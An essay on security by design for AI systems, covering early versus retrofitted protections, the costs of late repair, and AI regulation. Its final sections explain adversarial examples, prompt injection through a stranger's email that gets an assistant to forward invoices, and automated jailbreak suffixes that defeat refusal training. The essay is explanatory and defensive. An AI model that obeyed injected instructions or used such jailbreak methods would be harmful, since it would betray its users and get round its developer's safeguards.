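# Security by design for AI systems: why protections added late fail, and how trust depends on reliability

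## What security by design means

Security by design means engineering a system to resist attack from the start, before its structure is fixed. More commonly, developers build a system first and protect it afterwards. Security by design emerged from work on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, and since 2023 governments have urged AI developers to adopt it.

A user might ask an email assistant to find out when the plumber is coming and to confirm the time. The assistant searches the inbox, finds the message, and writes and sends a reply. Part of this work is done by a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules a programmer wrote. Everything else is ordinary software: the code that logs in to the mail server, passes messages to the model and turns the model's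 output into an actual email. A programmer can find the line in that code that decides whether a message goes out, but there is no such line to find in the model.

The company selling the assistant probably did not make the model. A developer trained it in stages. The first and largest stage was pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The developer then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it answer questions helpfully. By the time the assistant's builders receive the model, the developer has settled its architecture and most of what it has learned. The builders then connect it to tools, in this case functions for searching and sending mail. A language model connected to tools that let it act is called an agent.

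Whether the assistant is secure depends on who might attack it. A threat model is a description of who the attackers are, what they can reach and what they want. Here, anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model by sending an email. A stranger might want old invoices, password-reset links or a message sent in the user's name, and might try to get them by hiding instructions to the model in an email, which is called prompt injection. This threat model doesn't cover a dishonest employee with access to the company's servers, and a defence that works against the stranger may not stop the employee.

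A designed-in protection is a safeguard that follows from an early decision about training data, architecture or permissions. For example, the builders of an email assistant might decide, before they write any code, that it may draft replies but that only a click by the user sends them. A late-added protection is a safeguard put on or around a model or system whose main design is already fixed. The builders might instead release the assistant with full power to send mail and, after some complaints, install a filter that scans incoming mail for suspicious phrases. The filter may well stop many attacks, but the model still reads strangers' text and can still send mail, so security then depends on the filter catching each bad message.

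### What "early" can mean

The word "early" conflates a protection's timing, its depth in the system and whether it is on by default. A protection is early in time if the builders chose it before they built the parts that depend on it. It is deep if nobody can reach what it protects without going through it. It is on by default if users get it without doing anything.

A protection can easily have some of these properties without the others. On the first day of the project, a team might write an instruction telling the model never to forward passwords. The instruction is early and on by default, but it is shallow because the model reads it as more text, alongside whatever the stranger wrote. Another team might build a lock into the mail code that holds every message until the user approves it, but leave it switched off in a settings menu. That protection is deep, but most users will never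 turn it on.

### From patching holes to design principles

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. It paid for a panel of specialists to work out how. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's view that if a system is not designed to be secure from the start, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Designers of commercial operating systems had assumed that users would not be hostile. Their controls contained accidents, such as one user's faulty program writing into another's memory, but they had not planned for a user who writes a program to take control of the machine.

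The usual remedy was to hire a "tiger team" to break in, then repair the holes it found. Anderson objected that such a team could prove a system had flaws but could not prove it had none, because the team might have missed some. Every team the panel knew of had managed to break in. He also cited a large system whose owners and manufacturer made over 250 changes after a successful break-in. The changes and testing took 10 to 15 person-years, yet a second attack succeeded with less than a week of one person's effort.

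That is a single case, and Anderson did not name the system. His estimates of the cost of an attack are more informative. He put the cost of breaking into an unmodified system at $3,000, and into a repaired one at $8,000. If engineers rebuilt selected parts of the operating system, the cost rose to at least $100,000, and a complete redesign would block the attacker altogether. The low figures drew on experience with real penetration exercises, but the claim about complete redesign was a forecast, since nobody had yet built such a system. The jump between patching and partial rebuilding matters because both happen late. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explained the difference by noting that patches tend to obscure the ways in and have little effect on the underlying problems.

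Instead of patching, the panel wanted a reference monitor, a separate mechanism that checks every requested action against a policy before it happens. It had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed how a Honeywell operating system of the time fell short. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the check lapsed whenever the operating system acted on that user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big for anyone to examine fully. A language model with billions of learned parameters is much further from being small enough to analyse and test completely.

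Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) acknowledged that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three apply directly to the email assistant.

*Least privilege* is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. To summarise the morning's mail, the assistant has to read the inbox, but it does not need to send or delete messages or open the archive from ten years ago. If the model follows a hidden instruction during that task, it may try to send a message, but the software gives it no function for sending. The rule limits the damage the model's flaw can cause, though it does not remove the flaw.

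*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For the assistant, this covers not only replies but also calendar invitations and any forwarding rule that the model set up earlier, since these also carry text out of the mailbox. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an old check to save time. For example, a user who approved one reply to the plumber has not approved everything the assistant may later write to that address.

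*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The builders could list the addresses the assistant may write to, or the ones it may not. If they forget to put the user's dentist on a list of permitted addresses, the assistant refuses to write to the dentist and the user notices the same day. An omission from a list of forbidden addresses lets mail go out to a stranger, and possibly nobody ever notices. Builders will make mistakes with either list, so under this principle they use the list of permitted addresses, where people are more likely to notice them.

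Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as laws, so a violation is a reason to look harder at the design. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice but complete mediation had not.

### Microsoft, CISA and the guidelines for AI

Microsoft adopted security by design late and under pressure. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit its products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server, the security engineer Michael Howard recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all staff that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". The Windows division then had more than 8,000 developers,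 program managers and testers review its design and code, according to the profile accompanying Lipner's *Practical Assurance*. This work led to a standing procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how the procedure attached security work to each phase of development, including threat models during design and code-scanning tools during implementation.

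Windows already existed, so a review of its design and code on that scale looks more like Anderson's partial rebuilding than a switch to building protection in from the start. Gates's own example of the new priority was a change to the Outlook email program to stop viruses. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), which printed the memo in full, pointed out that Microsoft had made this simple repair only after years of public humiliation. James Forshaw, an outside researcher, thought exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than twenty years before, "and yet there are more places to look". This is one expert's impression, published in Microsoft's own collection celebrating the programme's anniversary.

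In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with other US agencies and partners from six more countries, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The guidance is addressed mainly to manufacturers, who had long left customers to apply fixes at their own expense. CISA called a product secure by design if its maker treats customers' security as a core business goal before development starts, and warned that the necessary investment "cannot be 'bolted on' later". A separate requirement, secure by default, was that the product should be safe to use out of the box at no extra charge, as new cars come with seatbelts. CISA expected that products built this way would still have vulnerabilities. Through its *Secure by Design* programme, it has also invited makers of business software to sign a pledge.

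Lindy Cameron, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the same case about AI in a speech that June, warning about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems. On 27 November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists agencies from 18 countries as signatories. Under the guidelines, the builders of an email assistant would first ask whether the job needs AI. They would then work out what happens to users if the learned component misbehaves, restrict the actions it can trigger, apply least privilege, and make users opt in to the riskier capabilities. They would treat a model from another company as untrusted code until they had scanned and isolated it.

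This document is non-binding advice, and it uses "secure by design" very broadly. It recommends guardrails around a model's outputs and monitoring of its inputs, both of which a company can add to a finished product, and it has a heading on following "a secure by design approach to updates". Used that way, the phrase covers nearly everything a careful company does over the life of a system. The claim that early protection works better than late protection depends on the narrower definition, and some real protections are hard to classify even under that definition.

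### Three hard cases

Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests after pretraining and before release. This is early from a customer's perspective, since every public version of the model has had the training, but late from the developer's, because the architecture is fixed and the model has already learned whatever the refusals are meant to hold back. It is also hard to judge how deeply the protection is built in. The training changes the model's own parameters, so there is no separate filter to remove, but nothing forces every request through a check. Refusal is a learned behavior, and some unusual wording may fail to trigger it. By the definitions above, refusal training is a late-added protection for the model, but it is part of the starting materials for the email assistant, whose builders chose a model that already had it.

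Suppose a company launches a model together with a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and halts the answer when those numbers resemble ones seen during harmful requests. The classifier has been on by default since launch, but it still counts as late-added because engineers had to train it on a finished model. If the company runs the model only on its own servers, users cannot skip the check, so it meets Anderson's demand that the mechanism run every time. It can still make mistakes, because the classifier is also a learned component and an attacker may find inputs that it misjudges. If the company instead let people download the model, they could leave the classifier out. The depth of this protection therefore depends more on an early decision about where the model runs than on the classifier.

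The old web browser is the opposite case, with a protection that was added late but is deep in the structure. Its code for displaying pages is full of memory errors, and years after release its makers put that code in a sandbox, a closed-off process that cannot open the user's files. The memory errors are still there, but the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits whatever the page contains, and an attacker who takes over the page code needs a second flaw to get out. CISA's guidance lists sandboxing among its secure-by-design tactics, as a way to keep one vulnerability from compromising a whole application, but it calls several other protections for old code insufficient because they do not adequately prevent exploitation.

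Whether a sandbox added to an existing browser counts as security by design depends on how far the makers rethink the browser's architecture and permissions. If they wrap the program and leave its design alone, the sandbox is a late addition. If they split the browser into parts and decide again what each part may access, the protection is designed into the rebuilt browser, even though the product is old. A team that inherits an email assistant with full sending rights can do the same by taking away the model's ability to send email and giving it to separate code that requires the user's approval.

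## The argument for building security in, and what late repair costs

The case for designing protection into an AI system, instead of adding it afterwards, rests on five premises:

1. Learned components have weaknesses that come from the way developers make them.
2. Protection added later leaves those weaknesses in place, and adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attack to suit it, get past it.
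3. Early decisions about data, architecture and permissions can limit the harm even when an attacker fools the model.
4. Late repair costs more than early protection.
5. Users who meet failures withdraw their trust, and much of the system's value goes with it.

A company could accept that its email assistant has weaknesses and still release it, planning to fix problems as they appear, because it can't foresee every attack. This plan is sensible if fixes are cheap and the damage in the meantime is small, but not if a hundred other features depend on the faulty part by the time the trouble shows. So where a late repair is possible at all, its cost determines how much the timing matters. Nearly all the evidence on that cost comes from ordinary software.

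### Boehm's curve and the 171 projects

The American software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that errors get more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. In his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, he plotted this increase using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and textbooks have copied the curve ever since. The cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold on large projects before the software reached customers, and less steeply on small ones.

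The usual explanation for why late repairs are harder is that later work builds on earlier work. If the developers of an email assistant change their minds during planning about whether it may send mail, they edit a sentence in the plan. A year later, the calendar feature, the out-of-office feature and several customers' own programs may all rely on the assistant sending mail, and someone has to find and change each of them.

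*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for evidence that defects are harder to fix the later they are found, and found little, most of it old. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. One later article on NASA projects listed nine sources as studies of the cost of errors, but only Boehm's had real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM had reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 between late and early fixes on large projects, without publishing the underlying figures. But NASA's Johnson Space Center had found that certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Milder versions of the claim still appear. *Memory unsafety*, part of Google's Android Open Source Project documentation for developers, puts the saving from finding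 bugs earlier at up to six times.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect entered the project and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each removal task, such as an inspection or a test, by the number of defects it dealt with. If Boehm's curve still held, a requirements mistake that survived until system testing should have taken far longer to deal with than one caught the same week. In the overwhelming majority of comparisons, the time per defect did not increase significantly.

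That is good evidence against a universal law, but it weakens the case for early security less than it first appears to. The typical project lasted about two months and produced 4,200 lines of code, and Boehm himself had found a flatter curve for small projects. Every team used the same development method, which included personal checklists and peer inspections. Two of the four researchers worked for the organization that had developed and promoted it. The measurements also stopped at delivery. Menzies and colleagues argued that the effect should still have been visible, because Boehm's curve rises steeply before delivery. This seems a fair reply to Boehm, but a security repair after release involves work that no developer's timesheet in the study could have recorded, such as finding out who runs the software, getting the new version to them, and doing both before attackers work out what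 the repair was for.

The study also mentions a million-line missile defence system on which the cost of fixes rose only slowly through coding and testing. I think this case is more useful than the averages.

 

Boehm attributed the low cost of late fixes there to a process that had removed the architectural risks early. Some of the researchers whom Menzies and colleagues surveyed similarly said that the cost of a late change depends on how adaptable the architecture is. A narrower version of the premise is easier to defend than Boehm's curve: a late repair is expensive when many other things depend on the faulty part, or when the repair has to reach many people who run their own copies.

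### Safer languages in Android

Android, Google's operating system for phones, offers evidence about security flaws in particular. Programmers wrote much of it in C and C++, which let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not. An attacker who triggers such a memory-safety flaw can often take over the program. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors because its compiler rejects code that breaks the language's memory rules.

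Google concentrates on preventing flaws in new Android code, as Vander Stoep (2025) explained in *Rust in Android*. The company did not rewrite the operating system. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

Google also found that the safer code took less work to produce. Its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. Developers had to withdraw Rust changes a quarter as often, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. These figures come from the company's own programme, not an experiment, so teams may have picked Rust for the parts that suited it. Changes to C++ code may also have been harder to review because the code was old, not because of the language. Such differences could explain some of the gap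 in review time, but are unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap in flaws.

A product does not have to be new to benefit from early protection. Android was more than ten years old when most of this happened, but Google made the decision before anyone wrote the new components.

### Retrofits that worked

Some large repairs to finished systems have succeeded. The early web had no encryption, so anyone on the network between a reader and a website could read or alter the pages. Netscape introduced an encrypted connection in the mid-1990s, but most sites did without it for about twenty years. Use then grew quickly. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues the certificates websites need for encryption, reported in February 2020 that 81% of page loads were encrypted, up from 58% in June 2017.

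This retrofit was possible because the server and browser handle encryption underneath the page, which can stay nearly the same. Sites could also switch one at a time. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated the work of getting them, and a few browser makers had enough power to press the remaining sites to follow. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". But the late start left a weakness, because browsers still accepted unencrypted connections and an attacker could sometimes direct a visitor to one. Engineers had to add a mechanism that lets sites make browsers refuse such connections.

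Browser makers managed a harder repair with site isolation. Chrome's sandbox already kept the code that displays pages away from the user's files, but pages from different sites could share a process. A malicious page that took over the process might then read data from a bank's page open in another tab. Site isolation gives each site its own process. Google turned site isolation on for almost all desktop users in 2018, after years of work, and estimated that it increased Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13%. It helped that Chrome had run pages in separate processes since its launch in 2008, that the web already had rules about which site may read what, and that Google could update nearly everyone's browser automatically.

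In both cases the engineers found an existing boundary in the software and strengthened it. The builders of an email assistant can do the same in the code around the model, for instance where that code hands a message to the mail server, but they have no comparable boundary inside the model.

### Recall: a redesign before release

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows laptops. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds, use AI on the laptop itself to analyse the pictures, and let users search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June, switched on by default. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had in 2002.

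Security researchers found that early versions of Recall kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database file. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, warned that malicious software could copy everything a person had read or typed for months, and Alexander Hagenah published a tool that did the copying. The laptop's disk encryption didn't prevent this, because Windows unlocks the disk when a user logs in, and any malicious program running then can read it.

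On 7 June Microsoft announced that users would have to turn Recall on themselves, and that the company would encrypt the database. Six days later it pulled the feature from the launch. The new design, published in September, used the laptop's security chip to protect the encryption keys. Software could process the pictures only inside an area of memory isolated from the rest of Windows, and only after the user confirmed their identity with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Users could also remove Recall. Testers received it in November 2024, and general release began in April 2025.

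Microsoft therefore lost about ten months. It could have lost much more, but few people outside the company had used the old version, so it didn't have to convert millions of exposed databases or rush to patch them. Windows already had the security chip, the protected memory and the identity check, which suggests that the first design could have used them. Outsiders raised the objection within about two weeks, and Microsoft would have found the same problem at the design stage with a threat model that included malicious software on the laptop.

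The redesign did not remove every problem. In December 2024, the technology site Tom's Hardware found that Recall's filter, meant to skip pictures showing passwords or card numbers, missed some card numbers. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its windows by default.

### PHP2Shell: a repair after release

Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build pages, powers some 70% of websites and had contained two serious flaws for more than a decade. Researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. In the first, if a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who arranged this could run commands on the server without a password. The second flaw could leave PHP pointing at memory that had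 belonged to an earlier request.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the repair was delayed. A developer working for the Foundation, which funds work on the language, noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit it, and other bugs looked more urgent. The security team drew up several possible repairs, which variously risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

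PHP's memory management and error handling were hard to repair late because nearly every request passes through them and a great deal of other people's software relied on how they behaved. The Foundation said this central position made the flaws both serious and hard to fix.

The team ran out of time on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported an attack that exploited the memory-limit flaw unconditionally. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Whittaker credits Calif's success partly to AI. The repair became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

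The plan was to give the biggest web hosts the patches privately and release them to everyone on 22 October. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online on 20 October. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, although distributors were still packaging the fix. That evening Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the new version.

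The mass attack that many people expected did not come that month. On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. Another researcher had seen 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up to favour the attacker. Three days later, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported real victims. One security firm had seen at least six successful exploitations, and another had found 24 compromised firewalls, two of them apparently in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attacker had gained full control of the firewalls by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux. On 30 October, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that over 22.6 million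 exposed systems might be vulnerable, but knew of no compromised WordPress site.

Whittaker thought the private warning to big hosts had worked, and that it was also lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) took up the continuing dispute over whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of victims can't settle that dispute, because the rush to patch probably helped keep the number low. The repair also continued past October. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

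Three months earlier, a flaw in WordPress, the website software, had shown how important it is to get a repair to users. Attackers were exploiting it about 90 minutes after the patch appeared on 17 July, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). But Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how WordPress could force automatic updates on the affected versions. PHP reaches servers through many hosts and distributors and is also built into devices such as firewalls, so nobody could update it everywhere at once. AI developers face both situations. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies.

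### Why firms still add security late

Competent companies keep choosing late repair even though it can be this painful. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study) argued that this happens because the people who could prevent the damage often have little reason to.

Software markets tend to reward the first company to enter. Each new user makes a product more attractive to the next, and customers who have learned one system and stored their files in it find it hard to switch. A company that spends an extra year on security may lose the market to a rival. Anderson described the resulting attitude as shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version three, and considered it perfectly rational. A new platform also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder. A vendor therefore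 benefits from being lax at first and tightening the rules once everyone depends on the platform. By the argument of the previous pages, that is when tightening them costs the most.

Buyers could correct this by paying more for secure products, but most can't tell which products are secure. A seller who has spent nothing on security can make the same promises as one who has spent a great deal, so careful sellers struggle to recover their costs.

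Security also depends on who pays when it fails. Anderson compared how different countries handled disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

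PHP has a similar problem. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors looks after PHP's security and asks the businesses that depend on PHP to contribute. Each business gains from a safer PHP whether it pays or not. AI has made the shortage worse because the team now receives far more reports. By the PHP Foundation's count, the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October 2026. In the same period it had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described something the team could not reproduce.

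Anderson's argument means that even if the premise about cost is true, it might not persuade a company to build security in early. Late repair may cost far more in total than early protection, but cost the company making the decision less.

### What the rules now require

Governments can change that calculation by holding the maker responsible. The UK government has started with a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which sets out 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of data and models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements are voluntary.

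Several of the code's provisions closely match the argument for early protection. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand attacks aimed at AI, and must give a system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, which is the same least privilege principle that applies to the email assistant. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities a product doesn't need, such as image processing in a text-only product. Other provisions cover weaknesses that will remain. If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell the companies that operate the system, and those companies must tell users. Developers who train on public data must record its origin, how they got it and what the model uses it for, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The code recommends, but does not require, that they also record the date.

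The British government wrote the code partly as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a technical specification in 2025 and then a full European standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the 13 principles. The standard does not bind anyone by itself, but buyers can now write it into contracts, which gives them some way to tell careful sellers from careless ones.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. Providers must design and develop these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The systems must resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change their behaviour or output. Where appropriate, the measures must address data poisoning, tampering with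 models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The wording allows protections added late, because a provider may prevent an attack or detect and respond to it. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed deadline. A company that expects to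 struggle with Article 15 therefore has a reason to release its product before the duties begin and leave the design alone afterwards.

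## Attacks through a model's inputs

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Such inputs are the most direct test of the first premise, that learned components have weaknesses because of how developers make them. The attackers choose only the model's inputs and don't alter the model or its training data.

### Components without a specification

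A programmer writing the address check in an email assistant can state exactly what it should do: return yes if the address is on the user's list, and no otherwise. This statement is a specification. Testers can check the code against it and, for a function this small, prove that the two agree on every possible input. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "this photo shows a dog" or "this email is urgent", so developers train a model instead. They collect examples labeled with the right answers and adjust the model's parameters until its answers mostly match.

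The examples cover almost none of the possible inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. CIFAR-10, a collection that researchers often use for experiments, contains 60,000 of them. Most of the others are noise, but a vast number differ from a picture in the collection only in that some pixels are a shade lighter or darker, and a person would see no difference. The examples don't determine how the model will answer on those. The model usually does well on new pictures from the same source, but an attacker searches for inputs that it gets wrong.

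Ordinary programs also have flaws that nobody has identified, and PHP had two for more than a decade. But everyone could agree that a stranger should not be able to run commands on a PHP server, and engineers could trace the flaws to particular code. If a model mistakes a slightly altered picture of a dog for a cat, a developer can train it on that picture but can't identify a faulty parameter or count the similar pictures it still misclassifies.

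### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a model *f* gives the right answer on an input *x*, which consists of features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, such as the brightness of each pixel. An adversarial example is a second input *x′* that meets two conditions:

- |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every feature *i*
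- *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

The number ε (epsilon) caps the change to any one feature. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, a change most people would barely notice.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013. Some researchers at first suspected that the great complexity of neural networks caused them. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that even a very simple model would be vulnerable to them if it had enough features.

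Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a particular input scores 1. An attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from 1 to −1, so the answer flips even though each feature moved by only 0.02.

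Random changes of the same size would barely move the score. Some would raise it and others lower it, so the typical total would be 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore work well on blurry or noisy pictures and still be easy to attack. In a linear model, the attacker can move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so having fewer features of the same weight limits the attack. With 100 features, the attacker could move the score by only 0.02.

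Many neural networks, though nonlinear overall, respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate whether to raise or lower each feature. An attacker without them can often prepare the attack on a similar model, because many adversarial examples work on more than one model.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019 based on the training data. They altered pictures very slightly so that an existing classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and labelled the result "cat". To a person, the new pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on them recognised cats in unaltered photos far better than chance. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like, in patterns people don't notice. On this account, the model learned the patterns that helped it classify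 its training examples. Nobody specified that it should use only patterns people can see, and it is hard to imagine how anyone would write such a specification.

### What adversarial training achieves

The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average error on the examples small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the *worst nearby* error small:

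min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here *y* is the right answer and *L* measures how far the model's answer is from it. For each picture, the computer first searches for the small change δ that increases *L* the most, then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the changed picture. The search takes several steps per picture, so training requires several times as much computation.

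Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Aleksander Madry and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 in 2017, their normally trained network got 95% of unaltered pictures right, but under 4% when they attacked it. The adversarially trained network got 87% right without an attack and 46% under one. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures probably fell because it had stopped using some of the faint patterns that Ilyas's group later studied. Those patterns help a network classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them.

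Both numbers have risen since. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under attack and 94% on unaltered pictures, using far more computing power and many artificially generated training pictures. In 2025, the top entries on RobustBench, a public ranking, scored around 75% under attack. Ordinary classifiers get more than 99% of the unaltered pictures right. Bartoldson's group put the realistic ceiling under attack at about 90%, because it found that some attacked pictures had changed so much that people could no longer name them correctly either.

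After more than a decade of research, attacks could still succeed on about a quarter of the test images, even though these were tiny pictures of only ten kinds of object. The limit ε also covers only one kind of change, so training against small shifts in brightness gives little assurance about a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign.

The definition of an adversarial example is also useful as a short specification that the answer must not change when the pixels barely change. Researchers can sometimes verify that a model meets it. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter built a classifier that was guaranteed, with very high confidence, to give the right answer on 49% of test pictures from the large ImageNet collection, as long as the total change to each picture stayed under a small limit. Language is harder to treat this way. Changing one word can reverse the meaning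 of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it, so no limit ε on the size of an edit separates the harmless edits from the rest.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as when the owner of an email assistant coaxes it into writing malicious software. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party whose text the model reads while working for the user, and the user is normally the victim. For example, a stranger's email might get the assistant to forward its owner's invoices. A safeguard against one kind of attack may be useless against the other. A filter for dangerous topics would not flag forwarding an invoice, because that is a normal task for an email assistant.

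Jailbreaks work because a model learns refusal, like everything else, as a tendency rather than a rule. Training only makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the dangerous ones in its training examples.

The results also look like a tendency rather than a programmed ban, which would not depend on whether the model was writing code or operating a computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model, a long report on how it tested the model. The 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards around it. For that card, Anthropic tested 61 coding requests that violate its usage policy, running each one ten times. Without the extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and another model, Claude Opus 5, refused 83.6% of the time. But when the task was to operate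 a computer through its screen, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of harmful tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt suggested two reasons why a model's tendency to refuse breaks down. The first is that developers also train models to be helpful and to follow instructions, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict with refusal. The second is that pretraining covers a far wider range of languages, formats and styles than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it has hardly learned to refuse.

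That same year, Andy Zou and colleagues connected jailbreaks to adversarial examples. They used the parameters of open-weight models to search automatically for strings of text that, when added to a request, made the models unlikely to refuse. The search resembles the attack on pictures, except that it has to swap whole pieces of text instead of slightly changing a brightness value. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose parameters the researchers had never seen.

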